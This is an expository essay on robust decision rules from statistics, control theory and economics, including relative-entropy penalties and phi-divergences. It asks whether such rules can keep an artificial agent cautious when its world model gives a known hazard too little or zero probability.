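# Robust decision rules for agents whose world model underrates a known hazard

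## The agent, its model and the hazard it underrates

A robust decision rule ranks actions by how well they perform under unfavourable models of the world as well as under the model that seems most credible. Statisticians, control engineers and economists have worked on such rules since the 1940s, because every model of a complicated system is an approximation, and a plan that is optimal under the model can do badly where the approximation fails. An artificial agent, for example, may plan with a model that gives too little probability, or none at all, to a harmful event that its designers know is possible. We call such an event a hazard. If the designers cannot fix the model, can they give the agent a rule pessimistic enough to keep it cautious?

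### Choosing by expected utility

The textbook agent has two parts, which *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) calls a world model and a utility function. In the simplest case, the world model is a probability model, which lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The outcomes with a probability above zero form the model's support. The utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how good it is. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. It then takes the action with the largest sum. The single model used in this calculation is the reference model, which engineers and economists also call the "nominal" or "approximating" model.

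The classical defence of this way of choosing comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. According to Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they held exactly one probability distribution and one utility scale. The axioms require consistent choices but not accurate beliefs, so an agent can satisfy all of them with a probability model that is badly wrong. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose goal is harmless but whose map labels a stretch of highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

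### A decision with a hidden hazard

Take an agent with two actions. The safe action is worth 0 whatever happens. The risky action is worth 1 if the hazard stays away and −99 if it strikes. Write *p* for the probability of the hazard, and the risky action has expected utility

1 × (1 − *p*) − 99 × *p* = 1 − 100*p*.

The risky action has an expected value of zero when *p* is 0.01. This is the critical probability, above which the safe action is better in expectation and below which the risky one is. The designers know that the true probability is 0.05, which makes the expected value of the risky action −4. Over a hundred rounds, an agent that always took the risk would on average gain 95 and lose 495.

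The agent, though, works from its own model's number.

| Probability of the hazard in the model | Value the agent computes for the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the true figure) | −4 | safe |
| 0.02 | −1 | safe |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | risky |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | risky |
| 0 | 1 | risky |

A model that puts the hazard at 0.02 when the true probability is 0.05 underestimates it by more than half, but the error does no harm because both values are above the critical probability of 0.01. The error does harm only when the model's estimate falls below 0.01. How far below hardly matters to this agent, because at one in a thousand, one in a million or zero it takes the same action and computes nearly the same value for it.

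Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, point out that how much harm a wrong model does depends on the decision it is used for. In their example, a statistician fits a normal curve to data that follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. With plenty of data, the statistician gets the mean about right, but the estimated probability of a particular range of values can be far off. This error can lead the statistician to underrate a hazard. Suppose the exponential has mean 1, the normal curve has the same mean and variance, and harm occurs whenever the quantity exceeds 4. The true probability of harm is about 0.018, but the normal curve gives about 0.0013. The critical probability of 0.01 lies between the two, so the statistician would take the risky action despite having the mean and variance exactly right.

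### Too low, zero, or absent

A model can underrate a hazard in three ways, and the difference between them barely affects expected utility. Levine's drone example can illustrate all three, with a few added details.

Suppose first that the map gives the probability of traffic at each landing spot, but lists it as 0.001 for the highway when it should be 0.05. The model includes the hazard and assigns it a positive probability, but that probability is too low.

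Now suppose the model gives traffic a probability of exactly zero. The model can still describe traffic as an outcome, and the designers can still assign it a utility of −99, but it lies outside the model's support. Any finite penalty, however large, therefore has no effect on the calculation.

In the last case, the model has no such outcome. Its only outcomes are "delivered" and "not delivered", and a pizza box in the fast lane counts as delivered. There is therefore no hazard probability to raise and no outcome to assign the −99 to. In Savage's terms, which Formenti borrows, the small world is the one a decision maker has spelled out, and the hazard exists only in the grand world, which she has not spelled out.

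An expected-utility agent values the risky action at 1 in both of the last two cases, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour which defect it has. The distinctions matter more for robust rules. Some of them treat a probability of one in a million very differently from a probability of zero, and even a rule that can put weight on an outcome rated at zero can do so only if the outcome is on the list.

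### What evidence can and cannot repair

The agent might learn from evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence is under that hypothesis. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a textbook chapter, Hansen and Sargent apply the rule to two rival models. The new probability of the first model is its likelihood times its prior, divided by the sum of that product over both models.

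Put "the hazard will strike if I act" against "it will not", and let the agent receive independent warnings before it acts, each ten times likelier if the hazard is there. An agent that starts at 0.001 crosses the critical probability at the second warning. One that starts at a millionth needs five. One that starts at zero computes

(10 × 0) / (10 × 0 + 1 × 1) = 0

and gets the same answer after the thousandth warning, because every further factor of ten multiplies a zero.

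The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the corresponding advice, which is to assign probability 0 only to what is logically false and probability 1 only to what is logically true. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. It should keep a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because even samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts would not persuade someone who had given it probability 0.

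If the hazard occurs and the agent had given it probability zero, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no answer. If the model doesn't include the outcome at all, the calculation still works but doesn't help, because the agent records the event as whichever listed outcome fits best, which for the drone is another successful delivery.

Cromwell's rule, which forbids assigning zero probability to a possible event, is good advice for whoever writes the prior. It is less useful to a designer who is given a finished model, and it allows any nonzero prior, however small. An agent that assigns the hazard a prior probability of one in a million satisfies the rule but still takes the risky action unless warnings arrive in time.

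### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

An agent can be made more cautious about several kinds of uncertainty, and economists have separated three of them. Hansen and Sargent define risk as unknown outcomes with known probabilities, ambiguity as not knowing how much weight to give rival probability models, and misspecification as not knowing how a model's probabilities are flawed. Formenti credits this division to Hansen and Marinacci's *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (2016). In Formenti's account, a decision maker facing ambiguity trusts that the true model is in her set of models, while one facing misspecification no longer does.

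Risk aversion is the familiar kind of caution. Someone who prefers a sure £45 to a coin toss for £100 or nothing is risk-averse, even with no doubts about the coin. In the running decision the payoffs are utilities, so they already include any risk aversion. The designers could add more by changing the loss from −99 to −1,999, which is the easiest fix but works only when the model underrates the hazard mildly. The change lowers the critical probability to 0.0005, so an agent whose model assigns the hazard a probability of 0.001 now chooses the safe option. An agent whose model assigns it a probability of one in a million would need a loss of about a million to do the same. If the model assigns it zero probability, no finite loss is large enough.

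The standard example of ambiguity aversion is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability model fits both choices. The first implies that black has a probability below one third. The second implies that red and yellow together have a probability below two thirds, which puts black above one third. The choices make sense if people judge each bet by the worst mixture the urn might contain, since red is sure to have a one-in-three chance while black might have none. Formenti thinks such choices are defensible on reflection when the stakes are high, and not just a common mistake. Either way, they express doubt about which model is right, within a range of mixtures that is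 certain to include the true one.

Fear of misspecification is the concern that none of the available models is correct. In an example from Bocconi University's *When models are wrong*, a government setting a carbon tax has several climate models, all of which may leave out variables that matter. If they all lack the same feedback, planning for the one with the worst forecast does not account for that feedback. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) calls a decision maker "misspecification neutral" if she guards against only the worst of her own models. However pessimistic she is about those models, she remains unprotected if the truth lies outside them. The paper proposes that she also consider probability distributions that no scientific argument supports, and discount them more heavily the further they lie from the models she takes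 seriously.

The line between ambiguity and misspecification is less clear in the mathematics than in the examples. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a 2023 journal article with the same title as the chapter, Hansen and Sargent argue that the axioms other economists had built on their robust-control work describe doubt about a prior over models. Doubt about the models themselves had originally motivated that work.

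The expected-utility agent in the running decision faces only risk, since it has one model and trusts it completely. Its designers know which number in that model is wrong, in which direction, and even by how much. This literature seldom covers that situation; the economists' decision maker suspects that her models are wrong somewhere but cannot tell where. A robust rule gives the agent only a general distrust of its model, instead of the designers' specific knowledge of the error.

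### Where robust rules came from

Abraham Wald gave the first axiomatic treatment, collected in a 1950 book. He treated a decision as a game against Nature, in which the statistician picks an action and Nature responds with the state of the world that is worst for that action. His minimax rule selects the action whose worst case is least bad. In the running decision, the worst case is 0 for the safe action and −99 for the risky one, so the rule selects the safe action whatever the probabilities, provided that the hazard is among the possible states. Watson and Holmes object that the rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation and ignores evidence about which states are plausible. The objection applies here too, because the rule would reject the risky action even if the hazard's true probability were one in a billion. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that Wald also assumed the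 correct model was in the set under consideration.

Engineers reached similar ideas while solving practical problems. An aircraft's control surfaces respond differently as its speed and altitude change, so a controller tuned to one set of equations must stay stable when another set applies. Engineers use robust control theory to design controllers that work even when the true equations differ somewhat from the assumed ones. Peter Whittle, whom Watson and Holmes treat as the theory's principal developer, worked out the best control when an imagined opponent, Nature, chooses disturbances to work against the operator, subject to a limit on their total size.

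In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule, partly to account for the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem. The rule replaces the single model with a set of models and scores each action by its expected utility under the least favourable one. This set can be much narrower than Wald's list of every possible state, so the rule can be less pessimistic than Wald's. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent then brought the engineers' approach into macroeconomics. Their decision maker keeps one reference model and guards against others near it, using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to define nearness. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (2002), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues connected the two approaches by treating the control theorist's set of perturbed models as Gilboa and Schmeidler's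 set of priors.

All these rules require someone to decide how much error to guard against. Hansen and Marinacci warn that the theory may offer little useful guidance on the decision if the set of possible errors is too large. A set that is too small may leave out the error that matters.

### Why not correct the model?

If the agent's model is a table that somebody typed in, the designers should correct the table, which is more direct than using a robust rule. They know that the hazard has a probability of 0.05, so they can enter that number and let the agent maximise expected utility.

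Many current AI agents have no such table. Levine notes that training produces an agent's world model, rather than engineers writing it by hand. Engineers often cannot interpret the internal representations of the systems they build with present methods. Developers can change a system's behaviour while it runs by using activation steering, which adjusts the values that a neural network computes internally, but Levine calls the technique often brittle and unreliable. A designer may therefore know the right probability but have no dependable way to put it into the model or check that it went in.

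Behaviour gives some information about what the model contains, though even a perfect diagnosis would not correct the model. Levine describes an agent that must choose between two treatments, where a hidden factor decides which one works. An experimenter varies the odds of that factor and notes the point at which the agent switches, which shows what effects the agent believes the treatments have. The same method works on the running decision if the designers can vary the loss. An agent whose model puts the hazard at 0.001 gives up the risky action once the loss passes 999, and an agent at one in a million gives it up once the loss passes 999,999. An agent that never gives it up either assigns the hazard zero probability or has no hazard in its model, and the test can't distinguish the two. Levine also reports a theorem of this kind by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that one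 can recover an approximately correct causal model from the choices of an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every local change to its environment. The theorem is of little help here, because an agent with a gap in its model will do badly under exactly the changes that bring the hazard into play.

The exact figure of 0.05 is also a simplification. Real designers more often know that a kind of accident happens too often to ignore, but don't know its probability. They may know of dozens of such accidents and suspect that the model mishandles some of them. A general rule requires less knowledge than repairing the model, since designers can set how far the agent distrusts its probabilities without first finding the wrong entry. How well the rule protects against these accidents depends on which departures from the reference model it takes into account and how heavily it weights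 them.

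## Hansen and Sargent's rule: a penalty on relative entropy

Hansen and Sargent's rule determines which departures from the reference model count, and how much, by penalizing each one according to its size, measured by relative entropy. The number θ (theta) sets the strength of the penalty.

### A game against an imagined adversary

The agent scores each action by imagining an adversary who replaces the reference model with one that makes the action's expected utility low. If the adversary could choose any model without penalty, it would put all the probability on the worst outcome, and the rule would be Wald's. Hansen and Sargent's rule penalizes the adversary by adding to the expected utility θ times the relative entropy of the new model from the reference model. An action's score is the lowest total the adversary can achieve, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

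When θ is very large, the penalty for tampering outweighs the adversary's gain, so the agent maximises expected utility. A smaller θ makes the agent more cautious. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, an online lecture on the method, warns against seeing such an agent as paranoid. The agent uses the adversary to calculate how badly an action could do across a range of models, and doesn't believe that anyone is trying to harm it.

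Relative entropy compares two lists of probabilities for the same outcomes. Let *q* be an outcome's probability in the reference model and *p* its probability in the adversary's model. For each outcome, take the natural logarithm of *p*/*q*, which measures how much better the adversary's model predicts that outcome. Then average these logarithms using the adversary's probabilities. For a hazard that either strikes or doesn't, this gives

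R = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

R is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Raising the hazard from 0.001 to 0.01, for example, costs about 0.014.

### The worst-case probabilities

The adversary's problem has an exact solution, which Hansen and Sargent derive in their textbook chapter. Number the outcomes, and let outcome *i* have utility *u*ᵢ and reference probability *q*ᵢ. The adversary picks probabilities *p*ᵢ that add up to one and make

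Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + θ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

as small as possible. At the minimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one outcome to another must leave the total unchanged. A little more probability on outcome *i* changes the total at the rate *u*ᵢ + θ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) + θ, so this quantity has to be the same for every outcome. That happens only if *p*ᵢ is proportional to *q*ᵢ exp(−*u*ᵢ/θ). Dividing by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

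*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ exp(−*u*ᵢ/θ) / E[exp(−*u*/θ)],

where E is the expectation under the reference model. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows as the outcome gets worse, and then rescales.

Substituting these probabilities into the adversary's total gives the action's score. The logarithm of *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ is now −*u*ᵢ/θ − ln E[exp(−*u*/θ)]. Multiplied by θ, its first part cancels the utilities, and what remains is

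score = −θ ln E[exp(−*u*/θ)].

The agent can therefore compute the score from its own reference model, without searching through any alternatives.

In the running example, the safe action is worth 0 whatever happens, so the adversary cannot lower its value by changing the probabilities, and its score is 0. For the risky action with θ = 20, the hazard's factor is exp(99/20), about 141, and the quiet outcome's factor is exp(−1/20), about 0.95. The tilt multiplies the odds of the hazard by their ratio, e⁵, or about 148.

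If an agent's model gives the hazard a probability of 0.001, the expectation in the formula is 0.999 × 0.951 + 0.001 × 141.2, or about 1.0915. The risky action's score is then −1.75, so the agent takes the safe action. The worst-case probability of the hazard is about 0.13, which gives the risky action an expected utility of −11.93. Adding the relative-entropy penalty of 10.18 gives the score of −1.75.

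If an agent initially gives the hazard a probability of one in a million, the rule multiplies the odds by the same 148, which raises the probability only to about 0.00015. The agent's score for taking the risk is 0.997, so it takes it. If the agent starts at zero, the probability stays at zero and the score is exactly 1, the same as under plain expected utility.

### The same choices from risk aversion

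Control engineers had already reached the formula through risk-sensitive control, in which the agent trusts its model completely but applies an exponential function to the total payoff before averaging, so that bad totals count disproportionately. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, credit D. H. Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) with showing that one can compute the risk-sensitive controller by solving a game with a penalised adversary. The two methods agree because ranking actions by the score −θ ln E[exp(−*u*/θ)] gives the same order as ranking them by −E[exp(−*u*/θ)], which is ordinary expected utility with a more risk-averse utility function.

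The equivalence shows how much protection the rule gives. With θ at 20, the risky action scores zero when the model gives the hazard a probability of about 0.00035, which replaces 0.01 as the critical probability. An expected-utility agent would have the same critical probability if the designers changed the loss from −99 to about −2,874. So in this decision the robust rule has the same effect as a larger loss, and both fail for the same reason when the model gives the hazard zero probability.

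The rule can still produce much more caution than a designer adjusting losses by hand would expect, because the tilt grows exponentially with the loss. With θ still at 20, an agent that puts the hazard at one in a million turns cautious once the true loss reaches about 216, while an expected-utility agent needs a loss of about a million. With a loss of 1,000, an agent following the rule would refuse the risk even if its model put the hazard at one in 10²⁰.

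The designers can also make the second agent refuse the gamble by lowering θ. At a θ of about 8.5, its worst-case probability rises to 0.11 and its score drops just below zero. An agent that initially puts the hazard at one in a billion needs a θ of about 5.2. But θ applies to the agent's whole model, including the parts that are right. Suppose the model correctly gives another hazard, with the same payoffs, a probability of two in a million. The gamble then has an expected value of 0.9998, but an agent with θ at 8.5 refuses it. Such an agent refuses nearly every gamble at those stakes, although the designers wanted it to be cautious about only one hazard.

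When losses have no upper limit, θ also has a lower bound. If θ is too low, the expectation in the formula can become infinite, which makes the score minus infinity. Hansen and colleagues exclude values of θ so low that every available action scores minus infinity, because the rule then cannot rank them.

### A fixed budget instead of a price

The designers can also replace the penalty with a limit, so that the adversary may use any model whose relative entropy from the reference model is at most some radius. The agent then scores each action by its lowest expected utility within that ball. Economists call these constraint preferences, and the version with a penalty multiplier preferences. The constraint form is the maxmin rule with the ball as its set of models. Hansen and colleagues show that for any radius whose problem has a solution, there is a θ for which the penalty form has the same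 solution. This θ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of relative entropy at which the adversary would choose to go just as far as the limit allows.

In the running example, the agent becomes cautious once the ball is large enough for the adversary to raise the hazard to 0.01. The table shows how large the ball must be.

| Probability of the hazard in the model | Score of the risky action at θ = 20 | θ below which the agent plays safe | Relative entropy needed to reach 0.01 |
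|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.75 | about 27.5 | 0.014 |
| 0.000001 | 0.997 | about 8.5 | 0.082 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.999997 | about 5.2 | 0.151 |
| 0 | 1 | none | infinite |

Each thousandfold cut in the model's probability adds only about 0.07 to the last column, because relative entropy depends on the logarithm of the ratio. A ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary raise the hazard's probability to about 0.037 for the first agent and 0.012 for the second, which is enough to make both play safe. No finite radius is enough for an agent whose model gives the hazard zero probability.

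A radius of 0.1 therefore protects the one-in-a-million agent but a θ of 20 does not, even though θ = 20 looks like the more pessimistic setting for the first agent. Under a penalty, the adversary raises the hazard's probability until a further increase would add more to the penalty than to the agent's expected loss. At θ = 20, it stops at a relative entropy of 0.51 if the hazard starts at 0.001, and at 0.0006 if the hazard starts at one in a million. Under a fixed radius, the adversary uses all the relative entropy it is allowed, whatever the starting probability. The correspondence between θ and the radius therefore changes with the reference model, and a fixed radius gives steadier protection when designers suspect that the model puts some hazard's probability far too low but don't know how far.

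When the agent acts repeatedly, the designers must also decide how the adversary may spread its budget over time. A total budget of 1.4 over a hundred independent rounds would let it raise the hazard from 0.001 to 0.01 in every round, or to about 0.29 in a single round. Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty*, object to letting the adversary concentrate its budget in this way. Their example is an aeroplane whose designers model the wind as random noise. With one budget for the whole flight, the controller may prepare for an absurdly strong gust at one moment and fly badly the rest of the time. They give the adversary a separate budget at each step, and the best controller is then a risk-sensitive one whose sensitivity varies over time. This makes the rule less wasteful for hazards that the model includes. It doesn't help with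 a hazard that the model puts at zero, because the adversary couldn't raise that hazard even with the whole flight's budget.

### Absolute continuity

The trouble comes from the term *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which grows slowly and without limit as *q* shrinks towards zero with *p* held at 0.01, and is infinite at *q* = 0. An adversary who gives any positive probability to an event that the reference model rules out therefore incurs an infinite penalty. A model is absolutely continuous with respect to the reference model if it gives probability zero to every event that the reference model does. Finite relative entropy requires this property, so every alternative that the rule takes into account also gives those events probability zero.

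In their chapter, Hansen and Sargent build in the restriction by writing each alternative model as the reference density multiplied by a ratio and assuming that the reference density is positive everywhere. An agent's model violates that assumption if it wrongly assigns zero density to a hazard.

Extreme pessimism doesn't help an agent that gives the hazard zero probability. As θ falls towards zero, the penalty for tampering with the model almost vanishes, and the score falls towards the utility of the worst outcome in the reference model's support. That utility is −99 for the agents that give the hazard a probability of 0.001 or one in a million. For the agent at zero, the worst outcome in the support is a quiet round, so the score stays at 1. The gap between the agents at one in a million and at zero therefore approaches 100, although their expected-utility scores differ by only 0.0001.

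Engineers have good reason to want an adversary that leaves improbable events alone. In *Beyond KL-divergence*, van Zutphen, Herceg and Antunes (2025) note that planning for the very worst disturbance makes a controller perform poorly in ordinary conditions. They split relative entropy into two parts and weight them separately. One part penalizes the adversary for relying on disturbances that are rare in the data, and the other rewards it for spreading its probability out. Equal weights give Hansen and Sargent's penalty. The first part contains the logarithm of the reference probability, so the penalty is infinite if the adversary raises a probability from zero. For an engineer whose data cover the conditions that matter, this part prevents wasted effort. But the designers in the running decision know of a hazard to which their model gives zero probability, so for them it removes the protection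 they wanted. Some other measures of distance between models give a finite penalty for raising a probability from zero.

### Gradual change and sudden events

Much of this theory describes systems that evolve continuously, where the meaning of absolute continuity is less obvious. The standard model is a diffusion, a path that moves without jumps. Its drift is its average direction of movement, and its volatility is the size of its random jitter. A drone in steady wind with small gusts is a rough example. Hansen and colleagues show that an adversary limited to finite relative entropy can change the drift but not the volatility.

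Alternative models can't change the volatility, because an observer could measure it exactly from a continuous record, however short, by adding up the squares of tiny movements. A model with a different volatility would assign probability one to a set of paths that has probability zero under the reference model. Drift is much harder to detect, since random fluctuations obscure it over any short period. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, concede that real data come at intervals, which weakens the argument that volatility can be measured exactly.

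In the continuous-time model, the adversary cannot increase a disturbance's standard deviation, but this limits the designers less than it seems to, because the adversary can still shift the mean towards the danger. Suppose that harm occurs when a normally distributed disturbance is more than three standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 0.0013 under the model. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the modelled one, the probability of crossing that same threshold is 0.023. Shifting the mean by one modelled standard deviation gives the same probability, with a relative entropy of 0.5.

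No such substitute exists for a sudden event. Anderson and colleagues add jumps to the reference model, each with an arrival rate, the expected number of arrivals per unit of time. Their adversary multiplies the arrival rate of a jump by

exp((value before the jump − value after it)/θ).

With θ at 20 and a jump that destroys 100 units of value, the factor is again about 148. The agent then flies as if an engine failure that its model rates at 0.001 per hour had a rate of 0.148 per hour. If the model sets the rate at zero, the adjusted rate is also zero, however large the factor is.

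An agent like this may fly closer to a crowd than one that allowed for a sudden loss of power, because it considers only continuous paths, on which trouble builds up gradually and leaves time to correct course. It can still look cautious, because it plans for headwinds, crosswinds and steady pushes towards obstacles that are worse than any its designers have recorded.

A hazard of 0.001 per round and one of 0.05 would certainly produce different frequencies in an infinite record, so each model would assign probability zero to the other's record. Hansen and colleagues require absolute continuity only over finite periods, and they discount relative entropy in the far future. The adversary can therefore still replace a hazard of 0.001 with one of 0.05, and the agent's doubt can persist. If the agent's model sets the hazard to zero, any model with a positive hazard fails even this weaker requirement,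 because it gives positive probability in the first round to an event with probability zero under the agent's model.

### How much doubt the data allow

Economists have proposed choosing the rule's θ by asking which models the available data could have ruled out. Anderson and colleagues imagine a statistician who has to decide which of two models produced a record. The statistician considers both equally likely at the start and picks the one under which the record is more probable. The detection error probability is the chance of picking wrongly, averaged over the two models. It is 0.5 when the record is useless for telling the models apart, and near zero when the record almost always identifies the right one. The economist computes the worst-case model for each θ and keeps the values of θ for which a statistician with the available record would have a real chance of confusing that model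 with the reference model.

This use of data makes sense only if the formula represents doubt about the model. If it represents risk aversion instead, θ describes an attitude toward gambles with known odds, and the length of the data record has no bearing on it. This choice of interpretation has mattered in finance, where explaining asset prices by risk aversion alone seemed to require implausible amounts of it. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes work by Francisco Barillas and colleagues (2009) in which modest doubt about the model replaces large risk aversion.

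The method does well on a hazard that the model merely rates too low. Suppose an agent's model puts the hazard at 0.001 and the agent has a record of twenty rounds. At θ = 20 the worst-case probability is 0.13, and a statistician would confuse the two models only about 4% of the time. The agent would probably have noticed a rate that high, so θ = 20 looks too cautious a setting. At θ = 25 the worst-case probability is 0.052, close to the true figure of 0.05, and the statistician would confuse the models about 18% of the time. The agent's score for the risky action is about −0.3, and it still chooses the safe action.

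Suppose the reference model puts the hazard's probability at zero, and a second model puts it at 1% per period. Under the second model, the chance that the hazard doesn't strike in a hundred periods is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The statistician picks the reference model if the hazard never strikes. If the reference model is true, the statistician always picks correctly, because the hazard can't strike. If the second model is true, the statistician picks wrongly about 37% of the time. The detection error probability is the average of these two error rates, which is half of 37%, or about 18%.

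By the economists' own standard, then, the agent should worry about the 1% model. But its relative entropy from the reference model is infinite, so the adversary can't use it, however small the penalty on relative entropy. Suppose instead that the reference model puts the hazard at 0.001 and the alternative puts it at 0.01. Over a hundred periods, the statistician confuses these two models about 23% of the time, not much more often than the first pair, yet their relative entropy is 1.4.

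Hansen and colleagues defend absolute continuity as a way to restrict attention to models that are hard to tell apart from the reference model. The 1% hazard shows that this restriction also excludes some models that are hard to tell apart. The first accident would prove the zero-hazard model wrong, so the relative entropy is infinite, even though the record may well contain no accident. Detection error takes into account how often an accident occurs within the record. Anderson and colleagues define their error formula so that it still works when one model allows events that the other rules out, so the test used to choose θ can handle a model that the penalty excludes. A designer worried about a rare disaster most needs the agent to be careful before the first accident.

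### The reply that the reference model should be good

The theory's defenders can answer that nobody meant it for such a model. Anderson and colleagues describe an agent who fears errors small enough to be hidden by random shocks. In many applications the economists even assume that the reference model is exactly right, so the agent's worry is "just in his head". On this view, a model that assigns zero probability to a 5% hazard is a bad approximation, and whoever built it should fix it before choosing θ.

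That is a fair answer from an economist who can rewrite the model, but the designers of a trained agent may not be able to rewrite theirs. It also assumes that someone can tell a good approximation from a bad one, and people usually judge that by fit to the data. After a hundred quiet periods, the zero-hazard model gives the record a probability of 1, and the true 1% model gives it 0.37, so the model that wrongly rules out the hazard fits better. *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2016) adds rival models around the first, but this would help only if one of the rivals gave the hazard some probability.

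A hazard missing from the model causes a different problem. Lowering θ far enough does make the agent refuse the dangerous action, but it also makes the agent refuse safe actions that the model rates the same. Suppose the drone's model has only two outcomes, "delivered", worth 1, and "not delivered", worth, say, −5, and gives a 1% chance of failing to deliver whether the drone lands on the highway or on a doorstep. At θ = 20 the adversary raises that chance to about 1.3%, and the drone lands on the highway. When θ falls to about 1.2, the drone finally prefers to stay at home, where it earns 0. It does so only to avoid a failed delivery, so it refuses the doorstep as firmly as the highway.

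## Rules that can add a hazard the model rates at zero

Relative entropy is one of the phi-divergences, a family of distances between probability models. Under some of the others, the adversary can raise a probability from zero for a finite penalty. Designers can replace relative entropy with one of these and keep the rest of Hansen and Sargent's set-up.

### Which distances let a hazard in

Each phi-divergence starts from a convex function φ(*t*) that is zero at *t* = 1 and never negative. For each outcome, take the ratio of the adversary's probability *p* to the reference probability *q* and apply φ to it. Then average the results using the reference probabilities:

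D = Σ *q*ᵢ φ(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

Choosing φ(*t*) = *t* ln *t* − *t* + 1 gives relative entropy.

The ratio *p*/*q* is undefined when *q* is zero, so the definition needs a convention for outcomes that the reference model rules out. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) uses the usual convention, in which such an outcome contributes *p* times the limit of φ(*t*)/*t* as *t* goes to infinity. This is because, if *t* = *p*/*q*, then *q* φ(*p*/*q*) equals *p* φ(*t*)/*t*, and *t* goes to infinity as *q* shrinks to zero.

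In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan use this limit to classify the divergences. If the limit is finite, the adversary can give some probability to an outcome that the reference model rates at zero, which they call popping. If it is infinite, no budget allows this. If φ(0) is finite, an adversary with enough budget can also cut a positive probability to zero, which they call suppressing.

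The table applies the test to six distances. The last three columns give the radius at which the adversary can raise the hazard in the running decision to the critical probability of 0.01.

| Distance | φ(*t*) | Limit of φ(*t*)/*t* | Radius needed from 0.001 | From 0.000001 | From 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | *t* ln *t* − *t* + 1 | infinite | 0.014 | 0.082 | infinite |
| Modified chi-square | (*t* − 1)² | infinite | 0.081 | 100 | infinite |
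| Chi-square | (*t* − 1)²/*t* | 1 | 0.0082 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Burg entropy | −ln *t* + *t* − 1 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| Hellinger | (√*t* − 1)² | 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of *t* − 1 | 1/2 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Under the four distances that can add a hazard the model rates at zero, an agent that rates the hazard at one in a million needs almost the same radius as an agent that rates it at zero, so the sharp break between "nearly impossible" and "impossible" disappears.

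The ordinary and modified chi-square distances are easy to confuse. Both add up squared differences between the two models' probabilities, but the modified version divides each square by the reference probability and the ordinary version divides it by the adversary's. The modified distance is therefore infinite if the adversary gives any probability to a hazard the reference model rates at zero, so only the ordinary version can add such a hazard.

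Burg entropy is relative entropy with the two models swapped. It averages the logarithms using the reference probabilities, so an outcome that the reference model rates at zero drops out of the average. The divergence then counts only the probability that the adversary takes from the other outcomes. If the agent rates the hazard at zero, raising it to probability *p* gives a divergence of −ln(1 − *p*). Love and Bayraksan note that several earlier papers on robust optimization call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is usually another name for relative entropy. A designer who copies a "KL ball" from the literature may therefore get a rule that either guards against zero-rated hazards or ignores them, depending on the order of the two models in the formula.

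They suggest avoiding distances that pop when the scenarios come only from observation and the problem is poorly understood in theory. Popping becomes attractive when the list also includes scenarios added by experts, because it gives weight to something that experts take seriously but nobody has yet recorded. The designers in the running decision are in a position close to this. Much of the literature doesn't cover scenarios with a reference probability of zero. Jin and colleagues, for example, study a family that includes Burg entropy and the Hellinger distance, but they assume that every reference probability is positive.

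Love and Bayraksan tried popping on a small planning problem in which a power company decides how much capacity to build for two generators before it knows the demand or how much of the time the generators will be available. With one observation of each of six scenarios, an adversary limited by Burg entropy gave the most costly scenario a probability of 0.78. When they removed that scenario's only observation, its reference probability fell to zero, but the adversary still gave it a probability of 0.63.

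Such a high figure comes from how they set the radius. They chose it so that the ball would be an approximate 95% confidence region for the true model, and five or six observations leave that region very wide. Applied to the running decision after *N* quiet rounds and no accidents, the method gives a radius of about 1.92/*N*. The adversary can then raise the hazard to 0.019 after a hundred quiet rounds, and the risky action scores −0.9. A relative-entropy ball of the same radius, which the same theorem supports equally well, leaves the hazard at zero from the first round. (The theorem holds for large samples, so both figures are rough for an outcome that nobody has observed.)

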